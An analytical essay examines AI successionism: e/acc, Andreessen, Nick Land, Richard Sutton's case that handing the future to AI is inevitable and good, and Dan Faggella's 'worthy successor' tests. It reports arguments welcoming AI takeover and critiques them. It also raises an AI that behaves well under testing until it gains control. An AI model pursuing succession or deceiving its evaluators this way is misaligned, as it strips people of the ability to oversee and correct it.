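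A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that e/acc's founder, Verdon, would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter says Verdon doesn't expect this to happen, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. But an outcome can be bad and still happen. Valuing consciousness also doesn't require keeping humans. If machines can be conscious, a world with trillions of them and no people could contain far more consciousness than ours. The commenter adds, rightly it seems, that much depends on whether one trusts markets to make AIs behave well. Markets make companies serve people who have money to spend or work to offer, and humans might end up with little of either.

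### Andreessen's masters of technology

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and is the movement's most influential ally. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Adam Smith and Andy Warhol are also on the list, so it doesn't prove that Andreessen agrees with everyone on it about everything. But he has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to RealClearBooks. He also borrows Land's language in the manifesto when he calls for a "techno-capital upward spiral" that continues forever.

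Andreessen, however, says nearly the opposite of Land about who benefits. He calls humans the masters of technology and writes that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that "all the machines work for us". The Immanent Frame quotes him as believing in "becoming fully human" through technology. If Andreessen means what he writes, the manifesto is not successionist, because machines that replaced us would no longer work for us.

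Andreessen gives little reason to expect machines to go on working for people. They have done so until now because people owned them, understood them and could turn them off. Andreessen also predicts an "intelligence takeoff", after which some of this may no longer be true. Land saw this problem and gave up on human control. Andreessen expects people to stay in control during a runaway process, but doesn't explain how they would.

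Andreessen's argument from human welfare has one advantage over the argument in the *Notes*, because evidence could count against it. If it became clear that faster AI would leave people worse off, his own argument would give him a reason to slow down, while someone following the will of the universe would have no such reason.

### Land and e/acc today

The clearest documented link between Land and e/acc is a footnote in Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The text calls capitalism a form of intelligence, and the footnote credits Land with emphasising the same idea in "his original founding text for accelerationism". The main text also looks forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from Land's "Meltdown". The founders therefore knew and used Land's ideas, but this doesn't show that they were his disciples, and e/acc's physics comes from other sources.

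Effective accelerationists and older accelerationists have both wanted to keep their distance from each other. Xenogothic (2023), in *Effective Accelerationism*, reports that e/acc's leaders were disgruntled when people grouped them with older accelerationists. Xenogothic writes from that older tradition and finds e/acc embarrassing because it has kept the enthusiasm for speed but dropped the wish for revolution.

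Land has been more relaxed about people who want acceleration but expect a different outcome. In Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land discusses some Marxists who want to speed up capitalism because they think it will make human labour obsolete and give everyone free time. He doubted the theory, but said that if they recommended acceleration, "then I'm your brother". He didn't mind where they thought it would lead, so the remark would also apply to Verdon and Andreessen, although he was not talking about them.

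Nick Land doesn't share the optimism of effective accelerationists. In October 2025 he told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He thought people could cooperate with the process but not command it.

By 2026 e/acc's supporters had money and political influence. Several had backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and Sobchak describes Andreessen as an official adviser to the White House. According to Vox, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build extremely efficient computers. Interest in the philosophy has also continued, including on podcasts from Andreessen's firm. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) covered e/acc's roots in thermodynamics, and two months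 later *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) was partly about Land.

Early in 2026 about a hundred people came to a San Francisco mansion to hear Land speak. RealClearBooks reports that many of those who followed him to a fire pit afterwards said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked him what the point of politics or having children was if humanity was doomed. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct self-improving machines towards human ends or whether AI would eat the universe, and said she felt an urge to make it stop. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

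## Why does Richard Sutton say that succession to AI is inevitable and good?

Richard Sutton, one of the most senior AI researchers, has argued for succession far more openly than Larry Page. He thinks nobody can prevent it, because no one runs the world and the most intelligent agents gain power over time. He also thinks we should welcome it as the next stage in the development of the universe. These claims need different kinds of support, and his case that succession is inevitable is much stronger than his case that it is good.

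Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A backgammon program rewarded for every win, for example, can learn after enough games to judge positions that nobody has explained to it. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest in computer science, for this work. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he considers large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, a "dead end" for superintelligence. The successors he has in mind would keep learning from their own experience for as long as they ran, rather than mainly imitating human writing.

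### From "very probably" to "inevitable"

In an early set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton asked whether human-level AI would "eventually, inevitably happen" and answered "Very probably, say 90%". He put the chance at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. He thought a ban would probably fail, because AI was too valuable and too many independent people could build it. The slides are undated, but one chart ends in 2014. They are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which was founded to reduce the risks of powerful technologies.

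In the same slides, Sutton extended the trend in computer Go and predicted a machine world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016, nine years ahead of that forecast. The error is a reason to distrust exact dates, but not to expect AI to arrive late.

The slides end with what he called the enslavement problem. If people make superintelligent slaves, he argued, they will have superintelligent adversaries. His alternative was closer to coexistence than to extinction. He proposed that people share power with AIs, include them in their "circle of empathy" and lose their "sense of entitlement". Humans would become less important, but he wanted legal, political and cultural arrangements to make sure things went well.

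Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another person against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. By that definition, an AI that wanted to help people would not be a slave, so successful alignment would avoid the problem he raised. Designing a mind to enjoy serving, as Moravec proposed, might still be wrong, but that needs a separate argument. Sutton's warning applies better to building an AI with goals of its own and then relying on restraints.

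He also considered a much worse outcome in a 2015 talk, quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He supposed that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In his July 2023 talk "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Jacobin's reporter that biological extinction was not the point, because our understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans".

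A post on Binance, a cryptocurrency site, places the July talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It also wrongly presents Sutton's "Alberta Plan" as a plan for transferring power to AI. The Alberta Plan lists twelve steps for machine learning research.

Sutton was more careful at a University of Toronto conference that year. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and argued that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools. He did not want to give every system a citizen's freedom, and named self-driving cars as an exception. He also said that alignment between humans and AIs doesn't need to be perfect, because people already live alongside others with different goals.

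By 2025 Sutton had replaced "very probably" with "inevitable". In June he told an audience in Singapore that AI was the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Yet when an investor asked him in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all," and predicted a more exciting world for humans (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

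Sutton's reassurance may not count for much, because he gave it in an interview with people who might fund his company and so had a reason not to predict the end of humanity. But his remarks are compatible, since he appears to hope that humans will do well and to believe that the future could still go well if they don't.

### The four steps

Sutton gave his fullest argument in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" from four steps:

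1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people disagree about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton used the same four steps in a speech in Shanghai that month. All four are empirical claims, the first about the world today and the others about what will happen, and none is a judgment about what is good. Patel accepted all four.

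The second and third steps are plausible if we wait long enough. Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, and it would be surprising if evolution had already found the best possible design. Sutton doesn't claim that researchers are close to either step. He said at MIT in May 2026 that the field still lacked reliable continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing old ones, after needing it for 40 years. The second step is stronger than his argument requires, since people might build a superintelligence without understanding how it works. Succession would then be no less likely, and it would probably be more dangerous.

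The fourth step is harder to assess. Humans have much more power than chimpanzees, and intelligence is a large part of the reason. Among humans, power depends much less on intelligence. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb were probably cleverer than most politicians, but politicians decided whether to drop it. Sutton can reply that a superintelligence would differ from us more than physicists differ from politicians. This is reasonable, but it makes the step depend on how large the gap in intelligence becomes and on whether AIs are free to use their advantage.

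Even a small advantage would matter if it lasted. Suppose AIs control 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 3 per cent. After *n* years, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is:

(1/99) × (1.10/1.03)ⁿ

This ratio reaches 1 after about 70 years, when AIs would own half of everything. Human wealth would have grown about eightfold by then. People could lose their lead while becoming much richer, and what happened next would depend on whether the AIs respected human property. The example also assumes that AIs can own wealth, which is a legal question that humans still decide.

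The steps don't quite establish that AI will replace humanity. Sutton's conclusion includes "augmented humans", people who have used technology to raise their own intelligence. If they ended up in charge, that would be a merger, which many opponents of AI successionism would be happy with. Sutton has also set no deadline, so someone could accept that succession will come and still want to delay it for several generations.

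### Could people decide not to?

The first step, that nobody governs the whole world, is true but too weak to show that succession is inevitable, because people can agree on a limit without a world government.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, partly because most countries signed a treaty promising not to acquire them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Other agreements have failed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

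These treaties show that countries with different interests can sometimes hold back, although AI would be harder to restrain than anything the treaties cover. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nuclear weapons can't do useful work such as running a company or designing a drug. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Sutton that AI-dominated futures could be good or bad and that people should choose carefully between them. But he rejects Sutton's assumption that humans will always be unable to coordinate, so he doesn't think AI dominance is the only option.

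Sutton's own research could make coordination harder. The most powerful AI systems currently need large data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find and count. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, that hopes to build a mind with a trillion adjustable parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this was impossible with current technology but might be possible in five to ten years. In support, Sutton calculated that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20.

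If they succeed, a government could no longer enforce a limit by watching data centres. This supports Sutton's claim that control will fail in the long run, but the outcome also depends on what people choose to build, because researchers who make a technology cheap enough to escape regulation help to make it inevitable.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make a broader argument in their essay "The future of AI is already written" (2025). They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in the subject. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that isolated civilisations developed many of the same technologies. In their view, physics and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop. They conclude that AI that can fully replace human workers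 will arrive, and that the only real choice is whether to speed up its arrival or leave that to others.

Their conclusion is about jobs, not extinction. But workers lose much of their power over employers when their work is no longer needed, so full automation could lead to humanity's replacement.

The historical examples are better evidence about discovery than about use. France and Italy knew the same physics, but France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. A defender of the essay could answer that Italy had other ways to get electricity, whereas a country without superintelligence would be helpless against a rival that had it. This seems to be the strongest argument for inevitability, but it shows only why a country would not stop alone, not why several countries could never stop together. If each believed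 that a superintelligence would escape its control, each would have a reason to want a limit that also bound its rivals.

Some of Sutton's colleagues are just as confident in the opposite direction. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018, said in a debate about extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." But people have built many dangerous things. The sensible view lies between LeCun's and Sutton's, and Sutton seems to have moved towards it in Toronto. According to Rifat, one point of agreement there was that history contains unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can change what happens.

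### Why would it be good?

Speaking with Patel, Sutton mostly kept his prediction separate from his approval. He said that he was trying to be realistic and then to ask "how we should feel about it". He combined them in *The future of AI*, the abstract for a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles. Sutton (2026) suggested seeing AI as a major step that the universe was bound to take, and wrote that if so, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

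If succession is inevitable, it makes sense to face it with courage, but inevitability alone is no reason to be proud of it. Sutton therefore needs a separate argument that succession would be good, and he has offered several.

One of Sutton's arguments is about cosmic progress. He told Patel that the universe has had four great stages: dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to things that someone designed. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, as when parents have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. But the makers of designed minds would understand them and could change them much faster, and those minds could then design others.

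But a new stage isn't necessarily a better one. A machine that felt nothing, or one that tortured people, would also be a designed entity and so fit into the fourth stage. Sutton is also more cautious about shorter trends. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that AI methods that make use of growing computing power eventually beat those that depend on human knowledge. When Patel asked whether this would still apply in the future, Sutton answered that it described 70 years of history and might not hold for the next 70. He drew that lesson from several separate fields, including chess and computer vision, whereas his four stages are based on the single history of the universe.

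His research also casts doubt on whether we will understand what we design. He told the MIT audience that an intelligent agent's core architecture might fit on about five pages of code, contain nothing specific to the world, and learn everything else from experience. Someone could understand all five pages and still not know what the agent had come to believe or want, just as a geneticist can't tell from a newborn's genes what the child will come to believe or want.

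Sutton also argues that humanity has done badly. He told Patel that he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that the tsar was governing Russia badly before the revolution, but someone who wanted change still had good reason to ask what the Bolsheviks would do before supporting them. Sutton agreed that we should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, but warned against thinking that we deserve to have it our way because "we are here first".

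That is a fair warning against entitlement, but it doesn't answer Patel, because someone who cared equally about humans and AIs would also want to know what a successor would do.

### Offspring with the wrong values

Sutton believes we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. He found it interesting that this feels like a choice even though people hold such strong views on it. He clearly prefers the first view. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he began by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

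Most people who don't want to die want to go on living with their families, and are not worried about their DNA. The remark is a good answer to someone who values the human species only for its biology, but nearly everyone else has concerns it doesn't address.

Patel's objection is stronger because it applies even if AIs really are our offspring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be very concerned about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. So kinship is no reason to trust a successor's values. If anything, thinking of AIs as our children should make us care more about how they turn out.

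One of Sutton's answers was that most people already have little influence over the world, including over who controls nuclear weapons. He made a similar point in an interview with Dan Faggella, which Faggella titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. An ordinary citizen does have very little power, but governments still depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and they can't ignore all of them at once. People might lose even this influence if machines did everything. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, as saying that humans are "very inefficient creatures for making money". She argued that if we end up with a future we like, it will be because we had power at the start and used it to shape the system around human values.

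Sutton also questioned whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel conceded that there probably aren't, but said that parents still try to raise honest children who will refuse to do harm. Sutton agreed that teaching children general principles was a reasonable comparison, and added that children will always develop values that seem strange to their grandparents.

Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning, makes it difficult to leave AIs to find their values for themselves, because somebody has to specify what counts as a reward before an agent can learn to pursue it. Designers who reward an agent only for making money have carelessly given it a goal rather than respected its freedom to choose its own. Continual learning also raises a problem for Patel, because an agent that starts with good values may lose them over years of learning, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that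 it won't.

Earlier in the interview, Sutton described a similar danger for the AIs themselves. A powerful digital mind might send out copies to learn and then absorb what they had learned. He warned that this new information could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and might destroy the mind instead of improving it. He was talking about security between machines, but the same caution seems equally wise for people who are about to give a machine power over their world.

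### Suspicion of central control

Sutton also makes a political argument, which doesn't depend on his history of the universe. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes a speech in which he said that calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals resemble censorship, tariffs and economic sanctions. He thinks fear drives all of them. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals and still benefit one another. In Singapore he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and warned that central authorities would abuse their power.

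This worry is serious, because an authority strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence would need considerable power over them, and might use it for other purposes. But Sutton puts such an authority in the same category as very different policies, such as a company training its own model to be honest, which does not involve taking control of anyone else.

Cooperation is also easier between parties who need each other, which was a problem for Moravec's trustworthy robots too. A superintelligence might eventually need nothing from us, and no human court could punish it for cheating. Sutton's answer in Singapore was to change the world in which AIs live so that they learn that cooperating is "the natural thing to do". That might work while humans have something to offer, but the fourth step of his argument implies that they will have less and less to offer.

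In Toronto, Agüera y Arcas said that people who fear AI wrongly assume that intelligence leads to dominance, and claimed that there were virtually no historical cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said that he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. But humans have driven hundreds of species to extinction, mostly by accident. Agüera y Arcas may have meant deliberate extermination, which is rarer, but accidental extinction is just as bad for the species that dies out.

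Sutton has an answer to the fear that one AI will become a tyrant. He and Javed think the world is too complicated for any single mind to understand, particularly because it contains other minds of the same size, so they expect many AIs with different experiences. This makes a single ruler less likely, but humans could also lose control to many AIs that cooperated with each other.

### Can succession be both voluntary and inevitable?

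Sutton made his most significant qualification near the end of the interview with Patel, when he said that any change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. He called this "a very important point". If he means it, an AI takeover that killed people against their will would be wrong, however intelligent the AIs were. This principle would also rule out much less violent kinds of succession, since billions of people might refuse to give up control even if nobody harmed them.

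Voluntary succession is difficult to reconcile with inevitability. A choice is voluntary only if people can say no, and Sutton's four steps imply that saying no will not work. He could mean that each person should be free to decide whether to augment themselves, but anyone who declined would still live in a world run by those who had accepted, or by AIs. He could also mean that voluntary succession is a goal we may not reach. In that case, people who want to slow down AI until the public has agreed to it are trying to meet his own condition, and he should not tell them that "we should not resist succession".

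### The same forecast without the welcome

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent a type of neural network that phones later used for speech recognition, has a view very close to Sutton's. For years he has told audiences that humans are one step in the universe's progress towards greater complexity, not the crown of creation. He expects AIs to spread into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and eventually take little interest in us. He finds this reassuring, because people don't usually fight wars against ants. Stephen Hawking made the opposite point in a passage that *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes, saying that someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

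In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton said it was quite conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", which sounds like something Sutton or Schmidhuber would say. He argued that digital intelligence could not have evolved by itself, so biological minds had to come first and build it. He added that the machines might keep us for a while to run the power stations. Hinton meant this as a warning, and had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. He accepts much of what Sutton predicts but finds it frightening, which suggests that the prediction alone does not give us a reason to be proud.

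Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told the same reporter that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future" and that this "should be criminalized". When the reporter asked what he would outlaw, he named attempts to create AIs that could defeat humans and would have "their own self-interest by design". Depending on how a court understood "self-interest", such a law might well cover the agents Sutton is trying to build.

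## What would make an AI a worthy successor?

Richard Sutton says little about what qualities an AI would need before people should welcome it as their successor. Dan Faggella treats this as the central question. He would hand over the future only to an AI that was conscious and could take life much further than humans can. Nobody knows how to test an AI for consciousness, so anyone who takes his conditions seriously has a good reason not to build a successor yet.

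### The flame and the torch

Faggella defines a worthy successor as an AI that surpasses humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, "subsequently", moral value, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. He founded Emerj, an AI market research company, and has interviewed nearly 1,000 leaders in the field, according to *After AGI with Dan Faggella*.

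He compares humanity to a torch that currently carries the flame of consciousness, or the capacity for experience and moral value. He thinks this flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He told the New York symposium that AI might carry it much further, to kinds of bliss and value that we can't imagine, and that if it can, we should let it. According to Vox, he contrasted such "cosmic questions" with questions that tie our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

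But lighting one torch from another doesn't put out the first. The image gives us a reason to create more conscious minds if we can, though Faggella needs another argument to show that they should replace ours.

Faggella's other main term is "potentia", which he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. It means all the powers a living thing can use to stay alive and act on the world. A limpet has little potentia, since it can clamp itself to a rock and graze on algae but not much else. Humans have far more, since they can store food, treat infections and warn each other about storms. Faggella wants potentia to keep growing, and he expects the minds that come after us to have powers as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a limpet's.

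A successor could have a lot of flame but little potentia, or the reverse. *After AGI with Dan Faggella* also covers the possibility of posthuman bliss inside advanced simulations. A machine that spent a million years in simulated bliss would have plenty of flame, but it might be helpless if its power supply failed. An unconscious fleet of self-repairing probes would have enormous potentia but no flame. Faggella wants both, so a system would have to pass several different tests.

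### How could a system show that it qualifies?

Capability and intelligence are the easiest to check. Researchers could give the system problems that no human has solved but whose answers people can verify, such as mathematical conjectures, where a separate program can check a proof line by line. But Faggella's standard is all of humanity, so beating the best mathematician wouldn't be enough. Humanity also grows food, runs hospitals and settles quarrels between neighbours, and a test can only cover the abilities its designers thought to include.

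Showing that a system can survive is much harder. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession* says that anyone who would prefer to replace every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, is crazy, because the system could not even sustain itself. It would need power stations, chip factories and mines, and in 2024 people ran all of those. A fair test would therefore be to let the AI run its own industry without human help, perhaps in a sealed settlement, and measure how long it lasts.

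Such a test would take a very long time to tell us much. If something has run for *n* years without failing, then as a rough rule we can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failing is below 3/*n* per year. After a perfect century, we could rule out a risk much above 3 per cent a year. But a settlement with a risk of 3 per cent a year has only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting another century. Running a hundred settlements at once would give us more data, though copies of one system would share the same flaws and might all fail for the same reason. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years, which by the same rule suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 100,000 a year. (This says nothing about dangers we have only recently invented, and nobody would be here to do the sum if we had died out.)

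For consciousness there is no accepted test at all. The obvious method is to ask, but language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which humans describe their feelings. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a system is conscious or not. A conscious system would say that it was conscious 99 per cent of the time, and an unconscious one trained on human writing would say so 95 per cent of the time. Once the system tells us it is conscious, the probability that it is telling the truth is:

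(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

So its answer has raised our estimate from 50 per cent to 51. These figures are invented, but the answer is weak evidence whenever both kinds of system are likely to give it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing an AI for consciousness by keeping it from learning anything about the subject and then seeing whether it understood ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving death. If it grasped them without having read about them, it might be drawing on its own experiences. This would be better evidence than a chatbot's claim to be conscious, but it would require training a very capable system on text with every reference to inner life removed, and human writing is full of them. A conscious system might also fail the test, as a baby would.

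Researchers could instead look inside the machine for whatever makes brains conscious, but theories disagree about what that is. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it broadcasts to all its parts, and a computer program could do that. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware and implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run.

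Moral value is the last item in Faggella's definition, and "subsequently" suggests that it follows from the others. This is doubtful, since a chess program plays better than any human and we owe it nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel describes a more plausible route in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. Many people think a human life matters more than a frog's, and classical utilitarians explain this by saying that humans have more or richer pleasures and pains. By the same reasoning, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than we are might deserve priority over us. But this depends on whether the machine feels anything, so the test for moral value can't be better than the test for consciousness.

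Even a machine with an immensely valuable life might be a terrible ruler. A being has high moral status if it matters a lot how its life goes, but that doesn't mean it cares about others, as it must if we are to trust it with power. Humans, for example, consider their own moral status far higher than that of frogs, but have done frogs great harm. Faggella's definition mentions neither honesty nor kindness, although people would surely want both in anything that was going to "determine the future". Researchers can look for these qualities in a system's behaviour, but a system that knew it was being tested to decide whether it should control the world would have a strong reason to behave well until it had that control.

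### What the guests want

On his podcast, The Trajectory, Faggella asks guests "how we should define and create a worthy successor". The episode with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, was supposed to be the sixth and last in a series on the subject, but the series had reached its thirtieth episode by the time the philosopher Benjamin Bratton appeared in *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*.

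The guests want different things. Sutton used his episode to argue that humanity never had control. The title of Bach's episode suggests a successor that can pursue goals over very long periods. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and designed life, and his episode is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. This standard makes a successor's worthiness depend entirely on consciousness, the one condition that nobody can check. It also seems too generous, because a conscious machine could still be cruel or miserable.

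Joe Carlsmith, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, gave an answer that many opponents of succession could accept. In his episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the worthy successor is a better civilisation that uses AI, not a machine that takes our place. On this view, people would not have to decide in advance what should succeed them, and their civilisation could revise its earlier judgements as it became wiser.

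Faggella has also interviewed Yoshua Bengio, who wants to outlaw some of what Sutton is trying to build, so appearing on the podcast doesn't mean that a guest favours succession. The range of answers makes the podcast worth listening to, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the standard, because people who have thought hard about worthiness don't agree on what it is.

### A successionist case for slowing down

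In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella sorts opinions about AI on a grid. One axis runs from preserving humanity as it is to letting intelligence "ascend" beyond it. The other runs from strict control of AI development to openness. The grid separates people's goals from their preferred methods. For example, someone can want posthuman minds to take over eventually and still want governments to restrain the companies trying to build them.

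Faggella told Wired in 2025 that his gatherings were, if anything, an argument for slowing AI progress so that it goes in the right direction. He also looks forward to what he calls the "political singularity", which London Futurists summarise as the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions.

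Faggella disagrees with effective accelerationism on this point. Neither he nor Guillaume Verdon puts the human species at the centre of the future. But Verdon trusts a process that nobody directs, which leaves little reason to stop and inspect the result. Faggella thinks a race between companies or countries could produce a powerful but worthless AI, because none of them is trying to create consciousness. In his view, they mostly want useful tools, and the first tool to escape our control is very unlikely to be the best possible successor.

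His cosmic ambitions strengthen the case for patience. If a successor's civilisation would last a billion years, waiting a century to build it would lose one ten-millionth of that time. If a century of research raised the chance of getting a conscious successor from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected value would rise by 2 per cent, which is 200,000 times the loss from the delay.

Delay could still be a mistake if something destroyed civilisation while we waited. In this example, waiting is worse if the chance of that happening over the century is above about 2 per cent, and a pessimist about nuclear war might put it higher. Someone who thinks the risk is that high therefore has a serious reason to hurry, even without any faith in the will of the universe.

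Faggella's policy also depends on how strict his test is, and a government couldn't work that out from the word "worthy". If he insists on knowing that a system is conscious, the pause he wants might last for centuries, but if he will accept a good guess, his policy could be close to Verdon's, with a short delay for an inspection.

### From a mansion to the Academy of Sciences

The campaign expanded from podcasts to in-person events in June 2025, when Faggella held a symposium in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which draws on Wired's coverage, quotes his claim on LinkedIn that the guests included founders of AI companies worth "$100 million to $5 billion" and most of the important philosophers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most intellectual work. As the host, Faggella is not the best source on his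 guests' importance, but *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, in Today's General Counsel, also reports about 100 attendees from major AI labs and intellectual circles.

The writer Ginevra Davis argued that it may be futile to build human values into AI, and proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, in which an AI would pursue values beyond our present understanding. But if we can't understand those values, we can't tell an AI that has found them from one that has gone wrong. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson was more cautious, warning that people are building AI without understanding consciousness and may end up with something they can neither control nor trust. Faggella closed the event by calling for "axiological cosmism" (axiology is the study of what is valuable), meaning that we should care about value throughout the cosmos and not only in human lives.

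Faggella told Wired that people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it because "the incentives don't permit it". Michael Druggan left xAI, Musk's AI company, in 2025 after posting about worthy successors. If he lost his job because of the posts, his case supports Faggella's point, but the timing alone doesn't prove that they were the reason. The following year, Musk himself posted about the success of a biological bootloader.

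Faggella held the second symposium in September at a more respectable venue, the New York Academy of Sciences. The guests included staff from AI labs and people from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy, according to Vox. He let Sigal Samuel attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers when quoting people. She therefore reports what a biologist and an AI researcher said over drinks without naming them. Her readers can't check how senior the two are, but the guests may have spoken more frankly because they wouldn't be named.

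At least one speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, disagreed with the whole idea and told the audience that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and said Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. The audience later applauded Faggella loudly.

### Who decides?

That remark raises a problem for Faggella. If people in almost every other room in the country would side with Carson, a public vote would probably reject a successor, however worthy it was. But if the people in Faggella's room decided, a few hundred enthusiasts would be giving away a world that belongs to everyone. His hopes for a political singularity suggest he wants the public to decide. If so, he has to accept that the public may reject a successor.

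Under the New York biologist's simpler plan, people would ask AI how best to merge humans with it, and then "take it off the leash" so that it could direct its own evolution and ours. This would leave the AI to judge its own worthiness. A superintelligence might be the best judge available, but we would have to know that it was trustworthy before we accepted its judgment of itself.

It is also unclear why a judgement made once should bind people for ever. Parliaments can repeal laws and voters can remove governments, but nobody could dismiss a successor that controlled the world. The successor might change, too. If it had a 1 per cent chance each century of losing whatever made it worthy, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of still being worthy after 10,000 years.

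An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that human values will also change dramatically over such long periods, and that the future may go badly by default, so a handover only has to be better than the alternative. The point about drift is fair, but humans who notice a mistake can still correct it while they are in charge.

Forethought also suggests a deal in which current values would govern the region of space around us, while AIs produced as much value as possible in distant places. Space is so large that each side could get nearly everything it wanted. This seems much fairer than handing over everything, because people who rejected the successor could go on living without it. But the deal would be hard to enforce, as would Moravec's arrangement, in which machines were also supposed to stay in space.

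The worst mistake would be to choose a charming system that felt nothing. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines someone in the future who finds "Claude 17" so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they prefer it to themselves and to any children they might have, and let it continue as their descendant instead. It would be easy to feel this way about a friend who was always kind and never tired. But a system could write compassionate and poetic words even if it felt nothing. Companies also train their models partly on what users like, so models will get better at seeming worthy whether or not they become worthy.

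Faggella's theory correctly implies that such a system should fail because it has no flame, but he has no way to identify such a system. The best he can do is refuse to hand anything over until someone can, and his own principles seem to require this.

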